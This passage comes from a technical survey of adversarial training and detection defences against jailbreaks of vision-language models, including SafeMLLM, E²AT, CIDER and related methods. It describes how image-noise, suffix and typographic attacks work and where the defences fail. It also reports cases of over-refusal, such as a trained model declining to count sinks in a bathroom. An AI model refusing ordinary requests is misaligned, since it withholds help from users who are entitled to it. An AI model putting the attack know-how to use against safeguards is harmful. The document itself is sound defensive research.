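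The researchers also tried a text-only safety dataset in place of VLGuard. The model then refused every plainly typed harmful request in a standard test, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time. A model seemed to need examples with images to learn to refuse requests in images, though SafeMLLM's results complicate this.

VLGuard was meant to defend against black-box attacks. In the same study, white-box attacks still made the fine-tuned models more harmful, although the models stayed safer than the originals.

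### R2D2 and CAT: adversarial training for text models

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains a text model against an attack called GCG. GCG searches for a string that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. Because text is made of separate tokens, GCG can't adjust it gradually as PGD adjusts pixels, so it has to test many substitutions. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

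CAT adds noise to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens. The attack replaces each token's embedding $E(v_i)$ with $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, where the length of $\delta_i$ is at most 5 to 10% of a typical embedding's. The altered vectors match no token, so no one could type the resulting prompt, but the search can follow the gradient and needs only ten steps. R2D2's training takes 299 times as much computation as CAT's.

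Both methods train the model to make safe answers more likely and harmful answers less likely under attack, while preserving its answers to ordinary requests.

Models trained with CAT also resisted attacks made of real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified language model, allowing more embedding noise during training lowers the theoretical limit on the error that an attack on the real input can cause. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a later method, MixAT, adds some attacks made of real tokens to the training and takes about as long to run as CAT.

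### How SafeMLLM trains a model

In the models Yin and colleagues used, the image vectors come before the text vectors. An attacker can alter the vectors before the question by changing the image, and add vectors after it by typing a suffix. SafeMLLM simulates both attacks with two blocks of noise, $P^h$ before the harmful question and $P^t$ after it. Each block has eight vectors, which start out as the embeddings of random words. The harmful questions come with no actual image.

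For each harmful question $x_n$, GPT-4-turbo writes a refusal, $r_n$, and the opening of an answer that agrees to help, $c_n$. Training then alternates between two steps.

**The attack step** freezes the model and adjusts the two blocks over 40 gradient steps to make the model agree. It raises the probability of $c_n$, and raises it relative to that of $r_n$ because a model may still refuse if the refusal stays likely enough. Unlike FARE and CAT, the method sets no explicit bound on the noise, so only the number and size of the steps limit it.

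**The defence step** freezes the blocks and updates the language model and the projector. It minimises a defence loss,

$$L_{\text{def}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(r_n)+\lambda\,\log\sigma\big(\log p(r_n)-\log p(c_n)\big)\Big],$$

where $p(r_n)$ is short for $p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$, the probability that the model writes the refusal when it receives the question between the two blocks, and $p(c_n)$ is the same for the agreement. The term $\log p(r_n)$ rewards the model for making the refusal likely. The term with $\lambda$, called the contrastive loss, rewards it for making the refusal likelier than the agreement. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and here it works out to

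$$\sigma\big(\log p(r_n)-\log p(c_n)\big)=\frac{p(r_n)}{p(r_n)+p(c_n)}.$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The attack step minimises the same formula with $r_n$ and $c_n$ exchanged.

The contrastive loss isn't enough by itself because the fraction can be high even when the model is unlikely to refuse. If the refusal had a probability of one in a million and the agreement one in a billion, the fraction would be 99.9%, but the model would almost certainly write neither. When Yin and colleagues trained with the contrastive loss alone, the model often produced strings of disconnected word fragments.

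A model could also do well on the defence loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, the defence step adds a utility loss,

$$L_{\text{utility}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(y_j\mid I_j,q_j),$$

where $I_j$ is an ordinary picture, $q_j$ a question about it and $y_j$ the correct answer. This loss falls as correct answers become more likely. The update minimises $L_{\text{def}}+L_{\text{utility}}$, and then the attack step starts again with new blocks. Training runs for 250 rounds, each with four harmful questions and four ordinary ones, and takes about four hours on one GPU.

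The small blocks keep the training time manageable. When the researchers computed noise on an actual image, which has 576 vectors, instead of the front block, the time per round on LLaVA-13B rose from 39 to 264 seconds, but the protection against an image attack was the same.

### Results against six attacks

Yin and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, all open models from 2023. They used six attacks, each with 40 to 162 harmful requests. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers and counted one as harmful only if it contained detailed harmful content, not just a promise to help.

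ImgJP and VAA perturb images with no limit on how far the pixels may change. VAA is the attack by Qi and colleagues that Schlarmann and colleagues used to test FARE. GCG and AutoDAN alter the text. All four are white-box attacks, which the researchers ran against the trained models. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are typographic attacks that need only black-box access. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six models, in per cent.

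| Attack | Undefended | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| VAA | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

For R2D2 and CAT, the researchers trained the language model separately and then reconnected it to the encoder and projector. CAT did surprisingly well against image noise, given that its training included no images. On the two LLaVA models, it cut ImgJP's success rate from 67% to 6.5%, close to SafeMLLM's 3%. Training with noise on words can apparently provide much of the resistance to noisy images. CAT did worse against AutoDAN, which still succeeded 29% of the time on these models, and FigStep, which succeeded 17% of the time.

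VLGuard was available only for LLaVA. It almost eliminated successful typographic attacks, cutting FigStep's success rate from 43% to 1% and MM-SafetyBench's from 25.3% to zero. Three white-box attacks still worked well, with success rates of 62% for ImgJP, 52.5% for GCG and 71% for AutoDAN. On the smaller LLaVA, ImgJP and GCG succeeded more often against VLGuard than against the undefended model. But VAA's success rate fell from 48.8% to 8.8%, so Yin and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that VLGuard can't defend against white-box attacks.

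Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers because even the figures for undefended models differ. FigStep succeeded against undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B 90.4% of the time in the tests by Zong and colleagues, but 40% of the time in the SafeMLLM tests. The two studies used different sets of requests, and the earlier one counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

The near-zero results also depend on how strong the attacks were. The researchers kept the settings from the original attack papers, which for ImgJP meant 100 steps. In the forced-sentence tests of FARE, even an undefended model looked partly robust when the attack stopped early, so 100 steps may be too few against a model trained to resist. The result against VAA is more convincing because that attack ran for 5,000 steps. VAA also aims for toxic text in general, whereas ImgJP tries to make the model begin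 by agreeing, the behaviour SafeMLLM trains against.

### What each part contributes

The researchers removed parts of the method and repeated the ImgJP attack on the three 13B models. With the full method, it never succeeded.

| Part removed | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise before the question | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Noise after the question | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Contrastive loss, in both steps | 23% | 18% | 0% |

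Removing the contrastive loss raised the average attack success rate the most, to 13.7%. The front block matters more than the back one here, as expected for an image attack. On LLaVA, removing components hardly changed the results, so the test cannot show which ones LLaVA needs. Yin and colleagues attribute the small change to the safety training of LLaVA's language model, Vicuna 1.5.

Removing the utility loss lowered the quality of ordinary answers, which GPT-4-turbo scored from 1 to 10. MiniGPT-4's score fell from 6.81 to 2.10, and InstructBLIP's fell from 7.34 to 1.97. The models had begun to refuse almost anything. When asked how many sinks were in a bathroom, one replied that it had to put safety and well-being first and could not provide the number.

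The models trained with the utility loss kept their general abilities. On MM-Vet, a test of 217 questions about pictures, five of the six scored slightly higher after training, and the sixth, InstructBLIP-7B, fell only from 29.8 to 29.1.

### Why training on noise also stopped typographic attacks

SafeMLLM's harmful training questions were all text, with none inside an image, yet the training reduced FigStep's success rate to zero. This is surprising because Zong and colleagues found that ordinary safety training on text left FigStep almost as effective as before.

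Yin and colleagues attribute this result to SafeMLLM's ability to generalise, but they ran no experiment to find the cause. Training on noise may teach the model to refuse when its input contains vectors that match no word, as image embeddings usually do. The comparison with the text-only methods partly fits this explanation. R2D2, which trains on real tokens, reduced FigStep's success rate from 35% to 26%, and CAT, which trains on noisy embeddings, reduced it to 18.7%. But unlike both, SafeMLLM also updates the projector and trains on ordinary pictures at the same time, and either difference could have helped.

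Another possibility is that the model refuses more often, including whenever an image looks like a page of text with a request to answer it. MM-Vet gives some evidence, because part of it tests whether a model can read text in images. LLaVA-7B scored 24.0 on that part before training and 24.1 after, and LLaVA-13B went from 25.9 to 27.1. Both models evidently still read harmless text in images and answer questions about it. InstructBLIP-7B fell from 22.6 to 13.5, and MiniGPT-4-13B from 14.2 to 9.3, so poorer reading or needless refusals may explain part of their safety. Testing the models on harmless questions in FigStep's image format could have settled the matter.

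Both typographic attacks display harmful words, so even if the models did learn to recognise harmful requests in pictures, these attacks don't test whether they can recognise harm that depends on combining image and text. SafeMLLM's training includes no examples of that kind, such as the neighbour's parcel.

### Training questions, test questions and harmless look-alikes

A model can do well on a safety test because it saw similar questions in training. SafeMLLM's 100 harmful training questions, written by GPT-3.5-turbo and checked by people, came from a different collection than the test requests. Yin and colleagues state that the ordinary questions in their quality test do not overlap with the training data, but they report no such check for the harmful ones. The few training questions they print concern riots, insults and coercion, while their sample test requests include hacking and insider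 trading. However, requests in both sets are usually short and obviously harmful. The results are therefore better evidence that the model can refuse requests on new subjects than that it can recognise subtler harmful requests.

They also did not test harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Models trained with related methods sometimes refuse these. Zong and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 such questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of them before training on VLGuard, 80.8% after training on VLGuard with ordinary examples mixed in, and 41.6% after training without the ordinary examples. The effect also varies by model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VLGuard made InternVL2-8B overdefensive and noticeably less helpful.

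Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar fault in R2D2. They wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests in HarmBench. The R2D2 model often refused them, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests written in that style. Models trained with CAT refused far fewer.

SafeMLLM may have the same problem. In its training, harmful questions never come with a picture and ordinary questions always do, so the model could learn to tell them apart partly by whether there is a picture. Both of the researchers' quality tests also consist of questions about pictures, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become too cautious in text-only conversation.

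### Later results

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SafeMLLM covers only images and text, so attacks through audio or video might get past it. They also acknowledge that it addresses only jailbreaks, not other security threats.

A revised version of the paper was presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Papernotes' *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, an outside summary of that version, gives somewhat weaker results than the earlier version. With SafeMLLM, ImgJP's average success rate fell from 51.3% to 5.2%, FigStep's from 38.0% to 1.0% and MM-SafetyBench's from 26.6% to 2.3%. The undefended rates also differ from those in the earlier version, so the averages probably cover a different set of models. The utility loss also appears to matter more for LLaVA than the 2025 experiments implied. Without it, LLaVA's MM-Vet score dropped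 from 37.8 to 21.6, whereas its quality score in the earlier version dropped only from 7.45 to 7.29.

The researchers have released evaluation code and the trained weights for the smaller LLaVA through Hugging Face's *SafeMLLM-LLaVA-7B* page, so outsiders can check some of these results. No outside group appears to have published a re-test of those weights.

Newer models would also test SafeMLLM's central simplification, which is to treat an image as a block of vectors in front of the question. Qwen3-VL also feeds image features directly into early layers of its language model, so an attacker who alters the image can affect layers where SafeMLLM, as designed, adds no noise.

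## E²AT: adversarial training on images and text together

E²AT, short for "efficient end-to-end adversarial training", attacks real images, whereas SafeMLLM imitates an attacked image with a block of eight noisy vectors. E²AT adds noise to a photograph and a computed suffix to a harmful question, then trains the projector and the language model to refuse the pair. The method first appeared in March 2025 under the name ProEAT.

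### How the training works

The image attack is PGD, the search that FARE also uses, with a noise bound of 8/255. Training adjusts the projector so that it gives the noisy image the same features as the clean one. If $F_p(x)$ stands for the vectors that the projector passes on for picture $x$, and $\delta$ is the noise, the projector loss is

$$L_{\text{projector}}=\big\|F_p(x+\delta)-F_p(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

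FARE does much the same for the encoder's output, but its target comes from a frozen copy of the original encoder. E²AT uses the same projector to produce both the target and the vectors compared with it. A projector that produced identical vectors for every picture would bring this loss to zero but give the language model no information about the picture, so E²AT also needs training on ordinary pictures to keep the vectors informative.

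For the joint training, the developers paired 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a widely used collection, with noisy ImageNet photographs. They computed suffixes for the text with 20 rounds of GCG, the attack that R2D2 also trains against. The adversarial loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse these pairs, and the normal loss, $L_{\text{normal}}$, falls as it gets better at answering ordinary questions about ordinary pictures.

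A fixed balance between the two losses could produce a model that refuses too much or too little. E²AT therefore keeps a running average $M$ of each loss and updates it at every step $t$:

$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)L_t .$$

The weight of each loss is its share of the two averages:

$$W_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}}+M_{\text{adv}}},\qquad W_{\text{normal}}=\frac{M_{\text{normal}}}{M_{\text{normal}}+M_{\text{adv}}}.$$

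Suppose the running averages are 1.0 for the normal loss and 3.0 for the adversarial loss. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, so training concentrates on refusals. If both losses are 1.0 in the next step and $\beta$ is 0.9, the adversarial average drops to $0.9\times3.0+0.1\times1.0=2.8$ and its weight to 0.74. More steps like this would bring the weights close to equal. The method also sets a minimum and a maximum for each weight.

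The total loss has one more term, meant to keep the model's behaviour close to that of a reference model. As the developers write it, the term subtracts the reference model's losses from the trained model's and multiplies the result by a constant. If the reference model and the loss weights stay fixed during an update, as is usual, the subtraction does not change the direction of training, and the term would only make each step larger.

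### Results on three models

The developers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bunny-1.0-4B and mPLUG-Owl2, open models from 2023 and 2024. They tested them on JailBreakV-28K, a fixed collection of 20,000 text jailbreaks and 8,000 image jailbreaks. The text jailbreaks are logic, persuasion and template attacks devised for text-only models. The image jailbreaks are the typographic attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. They measured accuracy with LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary questions about pictures. All figures are in per cent.

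| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, E²AT | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, E²AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 | 5.4 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| Bunny-1.0-4B | 26.6 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4 | 6.8 | 65.0 | 61.5 |

The developers call the attack figures weighted averages, but each equals the unweighted mean of the five attacks' success rates, so text attacks have three-fifths of the weight in every score. A judge based on LLaVA classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and it may well miss harmful answers that a stronger model or a person would catch.

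LLaVA's gain in accuracy probably means little. PAT, a defence that only adds an optimised prefix to the prompt, scored 60.7% on the same test.

Bunny's near-perfect result understates the loss of accuracy. Its accuracy of 54.7% matches the model after one pass through the training data, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. The attack rates in the main comparison match the model after two or three passes, when accuracy had fallen to 52.7% and 51.3% respectively. The real loss was therefore about 3 to 4 percentage points, not 0.7.

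The latest version of the paper reports that E²AT's average margin over "existing baselines" is 34%. This figure is the average drop, in percentage points, from the undefended models in the table above. The margin over the best competing defence is smaller, at about 6 points on LLaVA, 13 on Bunny and 16 on mPLUG-Owl2. The best competitor on LLaVA was VLGuard, which let through 11.2% of attacks. On the other two models it was BlueSuffix, which cleans the image and the text before the model receives them.

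In a separate test on MM-SafetyBench, E²AT cut LLaVA's average attack success rate from 29% to 1%, while VLGuard cut it to zero. Three of the 13 categories don't help compare the defences, because the undefended model never gave a harmful answer in them.

### Typographic attacks

None of the five attacks in the main comparison uses computed noise. The comparison is therefore an odd test of Robust CLIP, which is designed to resist such noise, but it is useful for seeing how well noise training works against text written in images.

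| Defence | LLaVA, FigStep | LLaVA, MM-SafetyBench attack | mPLUG-Owl2, FigStep | mPLUG-Owl2, MM-SafetyBench attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Robust CLIP | 34 | 25 | 4 | 13 |
| VLGuard | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| E²AT | 18 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Robust CLIP had little effect on FigStep attacks against LLaVA. The developers attribute this to weak training that settled into a poor solution, but a simpler explanation is that FigStep images contain no adversarial noise for the hardened encoder to resist.

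On mPLUG-Owl2, however, the same kind of training cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%, compared with 14% for E²AT. The developers hardened this model's encoder inside the complete model, because its original training had also updated the encoder. FigStep may have failed more often because the hardened model had become worse at reading, since its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 65.0% to 58.4%. The claim that encoder training does nothing against text in images therefore holds for LLaVA and Bunny but not for mPLUG-Owl2.

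Training on VLGuard, the small set of harmful and harmless picture examples, stopped both typographic attacks on LLaVA, but text template attacks still succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 8% for E²AT. E²AT's developers argue that training on VLGuard also damages the link between image and language, but they left VLGuard out of their accuracy comparison. The two methods seem to address different weaknesses, and nothing in their design prevents a developer from using both.

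E²AT's result on FigStep is harder to pin down. Training the projector alone brought FigStep's success rate on LLaVA down to 4%, and adding the language model and the text attacks left it at 18%. It would be easy to conclude that joint training makes typographic attacks more effective. But the rate also changed a great deal between versions of the joint training:

| Joint training of LLaVA | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench attack | Accuracy |
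|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 18 | 0 | 57.7 |
| Same two attacks, in a comparison of training attacks | 7 | 27 | 57.7 |
| Noise on word embeddings instead of a text suffix | 41 | 0 | 54.1 |
| One fixed refusal phrase instead of varied refusals | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

The first two rows use the same pair of training attacks and have the same accuracy, but their results differ on both typographic attacks. Separate training runs or different samples of test questions could explain this. Either way, a difference between 4% and 18% is too small to support a conclusion about joint training.

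The third row is a reason not to read too much into SafeMLLM's success against FigStep, because a broadly similar component left the attack slightly more effective than it was against the undefended model.

The developers trained the version in the last row, which got a perfect score, to refuse with a single stock sentence. The model also used that sentence on legitimate questions, and its accuracy fell below the undefended model's 54.5%. Training on varied refusals written by GPT-4 avoided most of that damage, but the FigStep attack worked again. Some of the protection against lettering in images may therefore have been over-refusal.

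### Which parts of the training matter

Experiments on Bunny, with one pass through the data, show the effect of each attack separately. Training with image noise alone cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 7%. Training with text suffixes alone left the average at 27% and raised the success rate of logic attacks from 23% to 40%.

The image noise therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, even against text-only attacks. The success rate of template attacks, for example, fell from 46% to 7% without any text attack in the training. SafeMLLM's results were similarly puzzling, since noise protected against attacks that use lettering. It is also unclear why the text-only version failed so badly, since it too learned to refuse harmful questions. These results come from a single run on one small model, which is not enough to settle the matter.

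The weighting rule appears to help usefulness more than safety. With fixed weights, Bunny let through about 6% of attacks and scored 52.3% on ordinary questions. With moving weights, the most accurate version let through 7% and scored 54.7%.

The size of the noise also affected the results. On LLaVA, FigStep succeeded 23% of the time after training at 4/255, 4% at 8/255 and never at 16/255. Accuracy was highest at 8/255, at 57.7%, and about five points lower at the other two settings. The developers suggest that strong noise works like a filter that cleans the image while preserving its meaning. But FigStep's harmful content is the image's meaning, so a filter that preserves meaning should leave the attack readable.

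### Attacks aimed at the trained model

JailBreakV-28K and MM-SafetyBench contain only fixed attacks, so low success rates on them say little about how E²AT fares against adaptive ones.

The developers also ran a smaller test on LLaVA with three adaptive attacks, making 100 attempts with each. BAP, which alters the image and the text together, succeeded 68 times against the original model and twice against the trained one. GCG fell from 98 successes to 8, and AutoDAN from 100 to 8. These are large improvements, although E²AT trains against GCG. None of the three attacks is typographic. FigStep, which is, still succeeded in 18% of cases with images not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who tried different wording or layouts would probably do better.

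The BAP result also seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues' failed attempt to train a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP on noisy images. That model wrote worse captions, and its accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. Malik and colleagues required correct answers about noisy images, whereas a model can defeat BAP by refusing, even if it can't make out the image.

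Joint training did help when it started from an encoder that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training. Accuracy under strong noise (8/255) rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Updating the encoder during this stage made the model less robust, which supports training only the projector and the language model, as E²AT does. The results also suggest that E²AT would work better with a hardened encoder.

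In a robot arm demonstration, the original LLaVA carried out instructions to move a bomb, put a knife on a teddy bear and put a used battery into an empty cup. The E²AT version refused all three. Its responses stated that it could not work out or report where the objects were, and none mentioned danger, so it can be hard to tell whether these were safe refusals or failures. The battery instruction is also fairly harmless, so refusing it could count as over-refusal.

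### Training against an attacker that learns

E²AT trains the model only against image noise and text suffixes, two attacks chosen in advance. An alternative is to train a second model to search for attacks that succeed.

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, built such an attacker from an image-editing model for their method, AOT. The defender, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers a question about a picture, such as where a phone is in relation to a bottle. The attacker tries to make it fail by adding or altering other things in the scene.

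Training alternates between the attacker and the defender for three rounds. The attacker earns a reward of 1 if the defender answers wrongly twice in a row, and 0.2 if the edit is valid but the defender answers correctly at least once. It earns nothing if it changes the objects mentioned in the question too much, because the original answer might no longer be correct. A program checks this by comparing the area around each object before and after the edit.

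The updated attacker then makes new pictures, and the defender tries each one ten times. Bao and colleagues keep the pictures that the defender gets right between three and seven times. When they trained only on the hardest pictures instead, the defender's score on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, fell by about four points.

The attacker's first examples showed only added objects, but it also learned to remove and replace objects and to make changes too small to see. The defender improved on VStar, HRBench-4K (which uses high-resolution pictures) and POPE (the test for invented objects).

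| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.1 | 77.1 |
| Clean pictures only | 74.8 | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| AOT, three rounds | 80.3 | 72.4 | 80.0 |

Most of the gain on HRBench-4K and POPE came from additional training on clean pictures. The attacker made a clear difference only on VStar. Training on the edited pictures also helped newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VStar rose from 79.0 to 86.6, compared with 81.9 after training on clean pictures.

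Bao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they describe their method as purely perceptual. Its rewards depend on questions with one correct answer, and they acknowledge that extending it to open-ended tasks remains difficult. Better perception alone would not make a model safer, because it can also help the model carry out harmful requests, such as using the name on a neighbour's parcel to write a more convincing note to the courier.

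*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned attacker to jailbreaks. The attacker is a vision-language model that writes the question without changing the picture. It either rewrites an existing jailbreak or invents a harmful question for a picture from an ordinary dataset. A separate safety model judges the defender's answer, and the attacker receives a reward if the answer is unsafe. Questions that succeed in at least half of several attempts are used in the defender's next round of training, with an equal number of ordinary examples.

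The defender earns a reward for refusing when it should and for answering when it should. A program detects refusals with a crude search for stock phrases, so nobody has to write reference answers. Dai and colleagues monitor training for needless refusals and repetitive attacks, and stop it if either model starts to exploit its reward. They report that attack success rates fell on four safety tests, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while general performance held steady.

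SecTOW's attacker could in principle discover compositional harm, because it often starts from a harmless picture. But it gets the same reward for a question that is plainly harmful by itself, so the reward gives it no particular push towards subtler ones. *CrossGuard*, by Zhang, Li and Lu, targets compositional harm. Their generator, ImpForge, also uses reinforcement learning, with rewards designed to produce image-text pairs that carry this kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues used the pairs, which span 14 domains, to build a safeguard. They attribute the lack of research on such attacks to a shortage of good examples.

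## CIDER: comparing an image with its text before and after denoising

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIDER, short for "cross-modality information detector". CIDER is designed to detect perturbation attacks, which add computed noise to an image, before they reach the model. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas FARE, SafeMLLM and E²AT train a model to withstand attacks.

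### Noise that makes an image resemble the request

CIDER looks for images that match their text suspiciously well but lose that match after denoising. Xu and colleagues reason that noise gets past a model's refusals by carrying the main harmful content of the request into the image. If so, the noise should move the image's embedding closer to the request's.

To check this, the CIDER researchers paired each of 40 harmful requests from HarmBench with five clean ImageNet photographs and five noisy images, giving 200 clean pairs and 200 attack pairs. The noisy images were made with the attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which the FARE researchers also used. For a given request, the noisy image was almost always more similar to the text than the clean one was.

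An image made with this attack works for many different requests, so the noise probably does not encode any single request. It may encode something that harmful requests have in common, or it may just move the image closer to text of any kind. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no harmless questions.

The similarity score between an image and a request was a poor test on its own. Some requests are fairly similar to almost any picture and others to almost none, so the scores of clean and noisy images overlapped. Xu and colleagues therefore score the same request against each image and a denoised copy of it, then compare the two scores.

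### How a diffusion model cleans an image

CIDER cleans images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. A program first mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

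The number $\alpha_t$ starts at 1, which leaves the picture unchanged, and falls towards 0 as noise replaces the picture. The network then removes the noise in small steps until the result resembles the natural pictures it was trained on. If the picture contains an attacker's pattern, the random noise overwhelms it, and the network was not trained to restore it.

DiffPure, the best-known denoising defence, denoises the image and passes the result to the model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have broken such defences by computing gradients through the whole denoising process.

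Fu and colleagues also prove that, when CLIP is used as a classifier, adding enough random noise to an attacked image makes its original category the most likely answer again. The proof assumes that CLIP would still recognise the clean image under the same amount of random noise. Stronger adversarial noise requires more random noise to counter it, so no single amount of denoising suits every image. CIDER therefore checks each image at several stages of denoising.

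### The algorithm

CIDER computes embeddings with the encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whichever model it protects. Let $v$ be the embedding of the typed text, $u_0$ the embedding of the original image, and $u_k$ the embedding of the image after $k$ denoising steps.

1. The program computes the cosine similarity of the original image and the text, $\cos(u_0,v)$.
2. It runs the denoiser for 350 steps. After every 50, it embeds the partly cleaned image and computes $\cos(u_k,v)$, which gives seven more scores.
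3. It flags the input if any of the seven lies below the original score by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{k\in\{50,100,\dots,350\}}\big[\cos(u_0,v)-\cos(u_k,v)\big]>\tau .$$

4. If it flags the input, it returns a fixed refusal and the model receives nothing. Otherwise the model receives the text and the original image, not the cleaned one.

To set $\tau$, Xu and colleagues measured the drop for harmful requests paired with clean images and chose the value that 95% of these pairs stayed under. They settled on 95% after checking what share of attack pairs each pass rate from 80% to 100% would catch.

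CIDER's detection rate depends heavily on which image-text pairs are tested. By design, it lets through about 95% of harmful requests paired with an ordinary, unaltered image, because it checks whether the image has been tampered with and relies on the model to refuse the request. LLaVA-1.5 often fails to refuse even without an attack, as the jailbreak test in the FARE paper showed.

The 95% also comes from a narrow set of inputs. The clean pairs seem to use the same five photographs as the first experiment. Their text was always a harmful request unrelated to the picture, whereas real users mostly ask about what is in their pictures.

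### An example with illustrative numbers

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, a value invented for this example. A user types a request for a cruel poem about a colleague and attaches either a clean holiday photograph or one with computed noise. Another user uploads a photograph of a sticky note with a question on it about how to read a flatmate's messages, and types "please help with the note".

| Image | Similarity before cleaning | Lowest similarity after cleaning | Drop | Result |
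|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean holiday photograph | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 | passes |
| Holiday photograph with noise | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | refused |
| Sticky note | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | passes |

The noise had raised the photograph's similarity to the request, and denoising removed most of that increase. The sticky note has the highest initial score of the three, but it passes the check because its letters remain after denoising.

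A threshold on the score itself, such as 0.32, would have caught the note but missed the noisy photograph. It would also have flagged a shopping list uploaded with the words "please help with the list", because the list matches its text as closely as the note matches its own.

### Results against perturbation attacks

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on two sets of harmful requests with images from the attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The sets were 160 requests from HarmBench and 200 questions drawn at random from RedTeam-2k, a collection compiled from five earlier datasets. They also tested CIDER against ImgJP, the image attack that the SafeMLLM researchers used. They used CIDER to protect four open models from 2023 and, in the HarmBench test, OpenAI's commercial GPT-4V. A classifier from HarmBench judged the answers. The table gives the detection rate and each open model's attack success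 rate before and after adding CIDER, in per cent.

| | HarmBench requests | RedTeam-2k requests | ImgJP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 79.7 | 81.4 | 93.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60 → 0 | 29.9 → 1.9 | 61.0 → 3.5 |
| MiniGPT4 | 57 → 9 | 43.8 → 15.6 | 52.5 → 4.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.3 after | 24.1 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.1 after | 10.6 → 2.4 | 6.5 → 0.0 |

InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL already resisted most of the attacks in the HarmBench test, so there were fewer successful attacks for CIDER to prevent. The detection rate is the same for every model because CIDER doesn't use the model it protects to detect attacks.

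The ImgJP result is the most encouraging. CIDER caught a larger share of ImgJP's images than of the other attack's, even though Xu and colleagues had examined only the other attack when they designed the test and set its threshold.

Each test nominally used 800 pairs of request and image, but far fewer than 800 separate attacks. In the HarmBench test, 800 pairs would mean five images for each of the 160 requests. However, the reported detection rate of 79.69% isn't a possible share of 800. It matches 510 out of 640, so it probably covers four images per request. Either way, the first two columns seem to depend on a handful of noisy images. The attacks were also fixed, and nobody had adapted them to get past CIDER.

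### How missed attacks can still fail

No attack succeeded on LLaVA although CIDER missed a fifth of them, because the model can still refuse what a detector lets through.

Attacks succeeded 60% of the time on the undefended LLaVA. If the fifth that CIDER missed had been typical, about 12% of all attempts would have succeeded, but the rate fell to zero. CIDER must therefore have missed mainly attacks that LLaVA resisted anyway. A likely reason is that CIDER uses LLaVA's own encoders, so noise too weak to move the embedding much was also too weak to affect the model.

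On MiniGPT4, which has a different image encoder, the attacks CIDER missed were about as effective as the rest. The same calculation predicts a success rate of 11.6%, and the actual rate was 9.2%. With the RedTeam-2k questions, CIDER missed 18.6% of the attacks and 15.6% of all attacks succeeded, so MiniGPT4 must have given harmful answers to more than four-fifths of the attacks that reached it.

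MiniGPT4 might answer some of those questions whatever picture is attached, and a test with clean images would have shown how many. Xu and colleagues conclude that one threshold works across models because attacks on different models leave similar noise. The detection rates support this, but a detection rate of about 80% evidently protects some models much better than others.

### A simpler denoiser and the running time

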